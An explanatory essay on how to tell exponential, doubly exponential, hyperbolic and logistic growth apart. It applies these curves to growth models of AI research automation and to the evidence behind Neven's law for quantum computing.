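# How claims of super-exponential technological progress are made and checked

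## Four shapes of growth and how they look on a chart

Engineers and economists often describe technological progress by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant and superexponential if it keeps shrinking. Some researchers and companies claim superexponential growth for certain technologies. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reported it for data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, mostly in records that begin in the nineteenth century. More recent claims concern quantum computers and artificial intelligence.

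In May 2019, Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory, told a Google symposium that quantum computers were gaining power relative to ordinary ones at a "doubly exponential" rate, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019). Exponential growth runs through powers of 2, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubly exponential growth runs through powers of powers of 2, such as 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. For Neven's statement to be true, the number of doublings so far must itself grow exponentially, for example from two by the first date to four by the second and eight by the third. It isn't enough for the quantum advantage to grow quickly, or even to grow faster every year. His claim specifies an exact shape of growth, and there are at least three other possible shapes.

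### The four curves

In the formulas that follow, S(t) is the size of the quantity at time t and e is the constant 2.718.

**Exponential growth** is growth at a constant percentage rate. Its formula is S(t) = S₀e^(kt), where S₀ is the starting size and k is the growth rate. Moore's law is the standard example. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for more than half a century, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023). Fifty years at that pace multiplies the count by about 33 million. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore put the doubling time at one year in his 1965 paper and revised it to two years in 1975, Nagy and colleagues note. Both versions are exponential, but over a decade, doubling every year gives a thousandfold increase, while doubling every two years gives a 32-fold one.

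**Doubly exponential growth** has an exponential in its exponent: S(t) = c·e^(ae^(bt)), with a, b and c constant. The logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially. The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed this shape for computing, describing the rate of exponential growth as "itself growing exponentially". The quantity is finite on every date, however steep the curve becomes.

**Hyperbolic growth** follows the formula S(t) = C/(t_s − t), where C is a constant and t_s is a fixed future date. As t approaches t_s, the denominator shrinks to zero and S grows without limit. Mathematicians call t_s a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the formula, and nobody expects a physical quantity to become infinite. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), world population followed such a curve from about 1700, with t_s at 2030, and then departed from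 it in the twenty-first century.

**Logistic growth** is the standard S-curve: S(t) = K/(1 + Be^(−kt)), where K is the ceiling and B sets how far below it the curve starts. The Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst devised it to correct Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows exponentially, adding a maximum that the environment can sustain (ThatsMaths, *A Simple Growth Function*, 2013). Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly exponential.

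Suppose four quantities each start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 10% a year. The hyperbolic one has its singularity in year 10, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 5.

| Year | Exponential, e^(0.1t) | Doubly exponential, e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) | Hyperbolic, 10/(10 − t) | Logistic, 5/(1 + 4e^(−0.125t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
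| 8 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 | 2.02 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10.00 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite | 2.33 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 595 | none | 3.76 |

After two years the four values lie within 3% of one another, so a measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference. The doubly exponential and hyperbolic curves are still close in year 5, halfway to the singularity. This similarity causes disputes. One group of researchers fitted a doubly exponential curve to the price indices of seven countries in hyperinflation, among them Germany in the early 1920s. In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou fitted curves with a singularity to the same seven episodes and argued that the two forms are practically indistinguishable until the singular date is very near.

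### Log scales

On an ordinary chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal additions, so 10, 20 and 30 are evenly spaced. On a logarithmic (log) scale, they represent equal multiplications, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year therefore appears on a log scale as a straight line, and the line's slope shows the growth rate. Moore used a log scale for the 1965 graph.

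An ordinary chart misleads by making a fast-growing curve look flat for a long time and then explode, so readers look for what happened at the bend. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, shows that for a hyperbola the bend is an illusion. Magnifying the stretch around it reveals a gradual turn.

On a log scale, the doubly exponential and hyperbolic curves both bend upwards, with the hyperbola approaching a vertical line at t_s. The logistic curve starts straight and then flattens. Processor clock speeds are a real example of flattening. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* reproduces a log chart on which clock speed leaves its straight line in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip stays on its own. A claim in 2010 that "computing" was growing exponentially was therefore true of transistor counts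 but not of clock speeds.

A log chart therefore separates exponential growth from the other shapes quite well. It is less good at telling one upward bend from another, because it is hard to judge by eye how sharply a line curves. Changing the vertical axis can help. Nielsen plots 1/S, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that slopes down to zero at the singular date. But this straightens only one of the four shapes, and a chart that treats them all alike is more useful.

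### Plotting the doubling time against the date

Such a chart puts the date on the horizontal axis and the doubling time on the vertical axis. The shape of each curve on it depends on the growth rate g, which is the yearly increase divided by the current size S. This rate is also the slope of the natural logarithm of S. The doubling time is T = ln 2/g, or about 0.693/g.

- For exponential growth the slope of the logarithm is k at every date, so T = ln 2/k. The plot is flat.
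- For doubly exponential growth the logarithm is ae^(bt) plus a constant, and its slope is abe^(bt). Hence T = (ln 2/ab)·e^(−bt). The doubling time decays exponentially: it halves over each equal interval and never reaches zero.
- For hyperbolic growth the logarithm is a constant minus ln(t_s − t), with slope 1/(t_s − t). Hence T = ln 2 × (t_s − t), a straight line that hits zero at t_s.
- For logistic growth g = k(1 − S/K), because the rate falls in proportion as the ceiling gets closer. Hence T = (ln 2/k)/(1 − S/K). The doubling time is almost flat at first and then rises, and halfway to the ceiling it is twice the value it began near. After that point it is hypothetical, since the quantity no longer has room to double.

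For the four example curves, the doubling times in years come out as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 0.9 | none | 22.4 |

In year 2 the sizes were all but identical, yet the doubling times already run from 5.5 to 7.3 years.

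DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, shows how to read the plot. According to a computer architecture textbook that Rieber quotes, manufacturers quadrupled chip capacity every three years for twenty years, doubling it every 1.5 years. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. The doubling time rose from 1.5 to 2 to 4 years. Saturating growth produces a rising line like this, but so could a series of separate slowdowns with no fixed ceiling.

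Nielsen argues that doubling times should be used only for exponential growth, because for other curves they change from one date to the next. This is a fair objection to quoting a single figure. Nielsen's illustrative hyperbola, with a singularity near the year 2078, takes 540 years to double from the year 1000, but the growth rate in that year implies about 750, because growth speeds up before the doubling is complete. The actual doubling time of a hyperbola is half the time left to the singularity, while the one calculated from the current growth rate is 0.693 of it. Plotted against the date, both fall in a straight line to zero at the singularity, so either can still be used to identify hyperbolic growth by how the doubling time changes.

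Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and each of two measurements taken a year apart can be 20% too high or too low. The measured increase may then be anywhere from 1.33-fold to threefold, and the apparent doubling time anywhere from 2.4 years down to about seven and a half months. Doubling times calculated from neighbouring measurements therefore scatter too widely to show a shape. Nagy and colleagues avoided this by fitting a curve to each whole dataset and computing the doubling times from the fitted curve. Their plots are straight because they fitted hyperbolic curves, which give a straight line whatever the data look like, so the plots reflect that assumption as well as the data.

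Growth can also take shapes other than these four. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) imagines a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is superexponential but neither hyperbolic nor doubly exponential. The size follows e^(0.05t²), and the doubling time shrinks in proportion to 1/t without reaching zero. Other curves become infinite on a finite date without being hyperbolas. ThatsMaths gives the formula e^(t/(1 + γt)), which is exponential when γ is zero, levels off when γ is positive and becomes infinite on a finite date when γ is negative. It calls the last case hyperbolic, but on the doubling-time plot that case falls to zero along a parabola, and Ord's classification puts growth of this type above every hyperbola. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is superexponential, but it is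 not enough to show that a singularity lies ahead.

### What the claims measure, and how people build them

Five quantities appear in most of the current claims.

- A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer, the counterpart of an ordinary bit, and the number of qubits on a chip is a common measure of the chip's size.
- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train an AI model.
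- Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance.
- An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. The nonprofit METR measures it, and in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* the length is the time a human expert needs, which says nothing about how long the AI runs.
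- The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines results on 41 AI benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR think the capabilities they track are also becoming harder to measure.

Anyone who claims that one of these quantities is accelerating has to choose a measure, choose the data and fit a curve, and each step can make curvature appear or disappear.

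The shape of growth depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo, the rating system for players, but Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Similarly, when Epoch AI launched ECI, it found that a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on ECI was exponential progress on the time horizon. Taking logarithms can also turn doubly exponential growth into plain exponential growth. It cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite on some date becomes infinite on the same date.

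The choice of data matters just as much. Nagy and colleagues used a record series, which keeps only results better than every earlier one, partly because their historical sources had gaps and the best result at each date was easiest to define. The start and end dates also affect the apparent shape. The DRAM figures look like exponential growth up to 1998, but like saturation when the series is extended to 2010. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

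Nagy and colleagues fitted four curves to each of their six datasets: an exponential, a doubly exponential, a hyperbolic and a piecewise exponential, which is two exponentials joined at a breakpoint, the date when the growth rate changes. The four curves were close together over the period of the data but diverged widely beyond it. In the piecewise curve, the doubling time is constant, drops once at the breakpoint and is then constant again. Someone who draws a smooth line through that drop will see a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and may extend the line to zero.

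## What kinds of feedback produce each shape

People expect a technology to improve faster than exponentially when each improvement makes the next one easier to achieve. For example, engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into faster computers that help design the next chips. The loop that gets most attention now is in artificial intelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems adding to the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce building better AI systems, which add to the workforce again. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

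The shape of growth depends on how much a larger quantity speeds up its own increase. Savings at a fixed interest rate involve feedback because they earn interest on past interest. Their growth is exponential rather than superexponential because the percentage rate stays constant.

### The growth law

Economists often express this feedback with the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant and r is the returns parameter. Each doubling of A multiplies the speed by 2^r. Dividing the speed by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1).

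- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Growth is slower than exponential, and at r = ½ the curve is quadratic.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is k at every size, and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate climbs as A rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

When r = 2, the equation is dA/dt = kA². Dividing both sides by A² makes the left side the rate at which 1/A falls, so 1/A falls by k every year from its starting value 1/A₀. This gives 1/A = 1/A₀ − kt, or A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kA₀). With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, the solution is A = 10/(10 − t), the hyperbola tabulated earlier.

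Other values of r above 1 give powers of a hyperbola. Each doubling of A multiplies the doubling time by 2^(1−r), so at r = 2 every doubling takes half as long as the one before. For every r above 1, a plot of doubling time against date is a straight line falling to zero, which is why all these curves count as hyperbolic. The table uses the same starting size and k throughout.

| r | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Singularity |
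|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 | none |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 9.31 | year 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.31 | infinite | year 20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | none | year 10 |

In year 5 the curves for r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by about 1%, although only the curve for r = 1.1 has a singularity.

### Population and ideas

World population followed a hyperbola for much of history, and Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, worked out a feedback loop that would produce one. In the model, more people means more inventors, and an invention costs the same however many people use it, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Following Malthus, population expands until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so the state of technology determines how many people the land can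 feed. If land accounts for a third of output, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, which is the growth law with r = 2.

Historical estimates roughly fit a pattern in which larger populations grow faster. Annual growth was about 0.06% in the first century, when the population was 170 million, 0.6% in 1800, when it was 900 million, and 2% in 1960, when it was 3 billion. The pattern has exceptions, such as the century of the Black Death. Across 37 periods since one million BC, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. Starting from the 1960 population, that figure implies a singularity in about 2023. Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers had already made a similar extrapolation in 1960 and arrived at Friday, November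 13, 2026, a date that Kremer takes to be a joke.

A good fit doesn't show that population was the cause, because technology might have accelerated on its own. Kremer tested this alternative against the modern record. For it to reproduce the historical curve, technology's growth rate would have to rise about eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology doubled after the Second World War, but no such jump followed. Among societies without contact with one another, those with larger populations also advanced faster, as the population loop predicts.

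The loop broke at the link between technology and births. Population can only grow so fast, and once technology grew faster, income per person began to rise. Richer families then had fewer children. In Kremer's figures, the population growth rate peaked at 2.0% in the 1960s and was 1.8% in the 1980s, although population stayed near the hyperbola for some time afterwards. Von Foerster's curve could not have predicted this because it included only population.

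### Superexponential growth without a singularity

In the growth law, every superexponential curve has a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from writing the feedback as a power of A. Suppose instead that dA/dt = f(A), where f is any positive function. The growth rate is then f(A)/A, and growth is superexponential if that ratio rises without limit.

When A grows at speed f(A), it reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting size to infinity is finite. The integral is the total time taken, since at size A, gaining a small amount dA takes time dA/f(A). Ord calls this requirement the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A² and a starting size of 1, the integral is exactly 1, so the singularity comes at t = 1.

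For f(A) = A log A, the integral of 1/f(A) grows like log(log A), which rises very slowly but without limit, so A is finite on every date. The logarithm of A grows at a rate of (dA/dt)/A, which here equals log A. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially, and A grows doubly exponentially. Starting from A = 2.718, the curve passes a million at t = 2.6 and 10^100 at t = 5.4.

Only a narrow range of functions gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. A log A does, but A(log A)² and A^1.001 both lead to a singularity. Ord still thinks A log A is plausible where the two factors have separate causes. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn from one another, their total output is proportional to A log A. But any duplication of effort could push growth out of this range.

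Kurzweil arrived at doubly exponential growth by two routes. In the better known one, from *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the methods that come out of one stage of progress help to create the next, and people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which adds a "second level of exponential growth". The other route is a set of equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. There, computing power is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power. This loop gives r = 1, so computers that help to build better computers produce only ordinary exponential growth. Growth becomes doubly exponential when the speed is also multiplied by the resources devoted to computing, which grow exponentially.

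In the essay, resources grow because the technology succeeds, but the equations make them grow on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to the technology. If resources were proportional to knowledge, the speed would be proportional to knowledge squared, and the curve would have a singularity. The doubly exponential result therefore depends on leaving out the link that the essay describes. It also depends on investment continuing to grow exponentially. If investment levelled off, knowledge would grow only exponentially.

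The second route is a network effect. Kurzweil argues that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users. He adds a term of this kind to the growth equation, which gives dW/dt = W + W log W, where W is knowledge. The doubly exponential column in the earlier tables follows this equation, slowed by a factor of ten.

Kurzweil rejected power laws with r above 1 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. The first reason is weak, since a doubly exponential curve also passes any finite limit, only somewhat later. The second depends on data, and Nagy and colleagues found that their data could not single out one superexponential curve.

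### Research that gets harder

The models above leave out the main reason to expect progress to slow down, which is that researchers use up the easy ideas first. In AI, they have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, and those gains can't be repeated. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken much more research labour over time.

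The economist Charles Jones built this into a growth model in 1995, and most recent work on AI feedback starts from it. The model is called semi-endogenous because progress comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. With L researchers and δ for their productivity, the equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

The exponent λ is at most 1 and represents duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 1.74, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β is positive and represents ideas getting harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, the same team achieves half the original growth rate once A has quadrupled.

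In this model, a fixed research workforce can't sustain even exponential growth, which requires the workforce itself to grow exponentially. Jones attributed past progress to population growth that technology had made possible.

The model changes once AI systems do the research. Let A stand for how efficiently AI software uses computing hardware, and let C be the amount of hardware that a company devotes to research. If AI does all the work, then the research workforce is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. Putting CA in place of L gives

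dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C held constant, this is the growth law with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β, so that the extra workforce from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next one. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3. Doubling A then multiplies research output by 1.74 and makes ideas 1.41 times harder to find, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.23.

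Many papers on AI, including the one by Chan and colleagues, use r for a different number, λ/β, which is the percentage growth in A for each 1% growth in the research workforce. It passes 1 when the exponent does, but otherwise the two differ. In the example above, λ/β is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3. Estimates of either number for AI vary widely, and a figure quoted without its definition is easy to misread.

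The weakest assumption in the derivation is L = CA, which treats more copies of an AI system as equivalent to better researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on this assumption some number of first-year computer science students could outperform the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of hardware. Progress accelerates without limit only if both improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more tasks.

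Ord sees a bias in the opposite direction. A model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour with no gain in its intelligence, so it could be a lower bound on what would happen if AI systems also became smarter. The lower bound makes sense if AI can already do every research task as well as a person, but Tadepalli's bottleneck applies until then.

Hardware could also limit the loop, because researchers need computing power to run experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if labour is a poor substitute for computing power, total research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Explosive growth would then require each idea to make the next one so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set off the explosion. The paper calls this condition fairly implausible.

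Other feedback loops could offset some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two to the semi-endogenous model. Advances in one research field raise productivity in others, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation of work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

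### The time one loop takes

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, as though each small improvement immediately sped up the next, but real feedback loops take time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before the next increase can begin. A continuous equation works well with steps that short, but in AI the step may be the months it takes to design and train a new model.

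Ord uses "generation time" for the time one trip round the feedback loop takes, and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on it. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1. If the feedback instead arrives in steps, so that A gains A² at the end of each 3-month trip, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after 15 months, 3,263,442. This growth is roughly doubly exponential, but A is finite after any number of trips. The same is true for any function f, because a finite number of finite gains always has a finite sum.

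The doubling time would be a misleading guide here. A doubles once on the first 3-month trip and grows 1,807-fold on the fifth, which is a doubling about every 8 days. The doubling time falls rapidly towards zero, but the generation time stays at 3 months, and a singularity requires the generation time to shrink.

Infinitely many trips around the feedback loop fit into a finite period only if the trips shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Trips of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … years meet it because they add up to 2 years. Trips of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … years don't, because their total grows without limit. If the condition holds, adding the same small amount on each trip is enough to produce a singularity, while even enormous gains per trip are not enough if it fails.

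The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. If computers did all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed took 2 years, the second would take 1 year and the third 6 months, with a singularity after 4 years. A gentler version is closer to current claims about AI. Suppose that a quantity doubles in 4 months, that each later doubling takes 10% less time, and that each doubling is one trip round the feedback loop. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and the series sums to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. In the growth law, this corresponds to an r of only 1.15. Part of the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, uses this kind of arithmetic.

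Now suppose that no doubling can take less than one month. The table compares the two cases.

| Doublings completed | Size | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 35.1 | 36.8 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 39.4 | 56.8 |
| infinitely many | infinite | 40 | never |

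The minimum doubling time takes effect at the fifteenth doubling. From then on the quantity doubles once a month, so its growth is exponential. By month 40 it is about 8 million times its original size, compared with about a thousand times at a constant 4 months per doubling. For the first 30 months, growth is the same with or without the minimum, so nobody could tell from the growth data from those months alone whether there was one.

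There is probably some minimum time that a feedback loop takes. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take 3 months or more. They suggest improving an existing model after its main training, or making training efficient enough to reach the same ability sooner, but say it is unclear how far these methods can go. Ord notes that some loops in AI take only seconds, such as when an agent rewrites the software that directs its own work. But such a loop improves only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains quickly if the model stayed the same.

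If each trip around the loop multiplies AI capability by a constant factor, Ord expects progress to be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, and then superexponential while automation shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress would be exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off. Someone who fitted a hyperbola to only the superexponential phase could predict a singularity that the loop would never reach.

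### What a singularity in a model predicts

Performance can't become infinite, so a trend fitted with a singularity must break before the singularity's date. Nagy and colleagues conclude that if information technology is on a hyperbolic curve, a change of regime is inevitable. Likewise, the equations in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues stop describing anything real at some point within the six years, and they don't model what would happen next.

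A hyperbola can still be useful before it stops fitting, because it can match the early part of a process that speeds itself up, just as an exponential fits the start of an S-curve. It climbs so steeply near the end that it might hold for only a few years and still cover a thousandfold or a millionfold increase. In that case it predicts the acceleration, but the exact date is much less reliable. Nagy and colleagues found their own estimated dates too uncertain to be useful for timing.

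Nobody can confirm a coming singularity by measuring feedback over a limited range, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every size up to infinity. Ord counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, since returns may be lower at sizes nobody has reached yet.

Kurzweil uses "Singularity" in a second sense, to mean a period of technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history, even though growth rates stay finite. That could happen on a doubly exponential curve or a steep enough exponential. Ord similarly notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its shape, society would face a decade's worth of progress every year without a mathematical singularity.

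Some quantities can follow an exact hyperbola to a singularity through steady improvement without feedback. Suppose a machine fails on 10% of its tasks and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five years and 100 after nine, and it becomes infinite in year 10, when failures stop. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this measure. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail on the kind of task in METR's test, but it could still be poor at other things, such as learning from few examples.

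## How the choice of measure shapes a claim: Neven's law in quantum computing

The progress of the machine with the steadily falling failure rate follows a hyperbola when measured in tasks per failure, but a straight line when measured in failures per hundred tasks. Most technologies offer a similar choice of measure. Suppose a quantity x starts at 10 and doubles every two years. Its base-2 logarithm grows linearly, rising by 1 every two years. The quantity 2^x grows doubly exponentially, because its base-2 logarithm is x, which grows exponentially.

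| Year | log₂ x | x | 2^x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 20 | about 1 million |
| 4 | 5.3 | 40 | about 1 trillion |
| 6 | 6.3 | 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 160 | 1.5 × 10^48 |

All three columns could accurately describe the same technology. Whether its progress counts as steady, exponential or doubly exponential depends on which column comes closest to measuring what people want from it.

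Two exponentials can also combine in two ways. Multiplying them only adds their growth rates, since e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t). If both factors double every two years, their product doubles every year, and its doubling time stays constant. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is a product of this kind. Putting one exponential into the exponent of the other gives a double exponential, as in the last column of the table. Neven's law is of this second kind, though Quanta Magazine attributed it to "two exponential factors combined with each other", which could describe either case.

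### From three chip tests to a law

The law began as an observation inside Google. In December 2018, researchers ran a calculation on Google's best quantum processor and reproduced it on a laptop. In January they repeated the test on an improved chip and needed a powerful desktop computer to reproduce the result. By February no computer in the building could do it, and Neven had to ask for a larger share of Google's server network to run jobs on a million processors.

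Neven's explanation is that the computation needed to simulate a quantum chip on a classical (ordinary) computer grows exponentially with the chip's size, and that chip size grows exponentially with time. He says the chips grow because Google's engineers keep lowering the error rate, which lets them build larger processors.

The claim about the resources needed for simulation follows from quantum mechanics. The state of n qubits consists of 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits. The most direct simulation stores them all and updates them after every gate, an elementary operation on one or two qubits. Each extra qubit therefore doubles the memory needed. At 8 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits need 8.6 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop. Forty qubits need 8.8 terabytes, and 50 need 9 petabytes, almost the entire memory of Frontier, the American supercomputer that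 researchers usually choose for these comparisons.

If the number of usable qubits doubles every T years from a starting value n₀, the classical computing needed to simulate them grows as 2^(n₀ × 2^(t/T)), which is doubly exponential. If engineers instead add the same number of qubits every year, it grows only exponentially. The claim therefore depends on how n changes with time, and the three tests are weak evidence about that. Going from an eight-processor laptop to a million processors is an increase of about 125,000 times, or 17 doublings. A steady gain equivalent to eight or nine qubits a month would have taken Google from the laptop to the server network just as quickly. Neven's description, "nothing is happening, nothing is happening, and then whoops", also fits an ordinary exponential.

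An article in The Conversation objected that a handful of prototypes, built over a year or less, could fit many patterns of growth. In *Quanta of Solace*, a June 2019 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was reluctant to fit any curve to numbers that hadn't yet exceeded about 50. He still thought that the progress was real and that sceptics of quantum computing now had to explain where it would stop.

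The idea was older than Neven's talk. In *On The Dowling-"Neven" Law*, the physicist Jonathan Dowling (2019) reprinted a passage from a 2013 book that made the same argument under the name "Moore's Law for Quantum Computing". Dowling called the step from exponential qubit growth to doubly exponential power a "trivial observation" for specialists. The book forecast 1,000 qubits in an ion trap (a device that holds charged atoms for use as qubits) around 2020 and a billion by 2080, a doubling every three years. In 2026 the largest ion-trap machine from Quantinuum, a leading builder of them, had 98 qubits.

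The three authors also measured different things. Dowling counted the amplitudes. Aaronson's paraphrase of the law referred to how hard it is to simulate the best quantum computer on a fixed classical one. Neven compared quantum computers with classical computers in general, which keep improving, so his version also depends on what classical programmers do.

Rose's law concerns only the number of qubits, with a doubling time of about 18 months. The investor Steve Jurvetson named it after Geordie Rose, a founder of the Canadian company D-Wave. D-Wave builds annealers, which let a large set of linked qubits settle towards a low-energy arrangement that represents the answer to an optimisation problem. Its chips went from 128 qubits in 2011 to 2,048 in 2017, which fits the law well. The 2020 model had just over 5,000, and the 2025 model had about 4,400 with more connections between them. Under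 Rose's law, the 2025 model would have had nearly 100,000. Even while the law held, 2^n would have been a poor measure of an annealer's power, because the machine can't run arbitrary circuits of gates.

### Qubit counts and error rates since 2019

Google's main test is random circuit sampling. A program picks gates at random and applies them to n qubits in successive layers, called cycles. Measuring the qubits then gives a string of n bits. The task is to produce about a million strings with the probabilities that the circuit determines. The strings have almost no practical use, but researchers chose the task because it is very hard for classical computers and a noisy quantum chip can still attempt it.

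Noise limits the size of the circuit. If each gate fails with probability ε, the chance that a circuit of G gates runs without a failure is about e^(−εG). This probability is roughly the fidelity, the standard score for such experiments. All of Google's record runs had fidelities of only 0.1% to 0.2%, which is still enough to distinguish the output from random strings.

| Date | Qubits | Cycles | Fidelity | Average two-qubit gate error |
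|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 53 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.50% |
| April 2023 | 67 | 32 | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| December 2024 | 103 | 40 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

The 2023 figures come from *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023), which also describes a run with 70 qubits and 24 cycles. The 2024 figures come from Google Quantum AI's *Willow Spec Sheet* (2024). The Willow chip has 105 qubits, and the test used 103 of them.

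Between October 2019 and December 2024, the number of qubits rose from 53 to 103, a doubling time of about 5.3 years. Dowling wrote in July 2019 that the number of superconducting qubits, the type Google uses, was doubling every six months. At that pace, 53 qubits would have become about 65,000 by the end of 2024.

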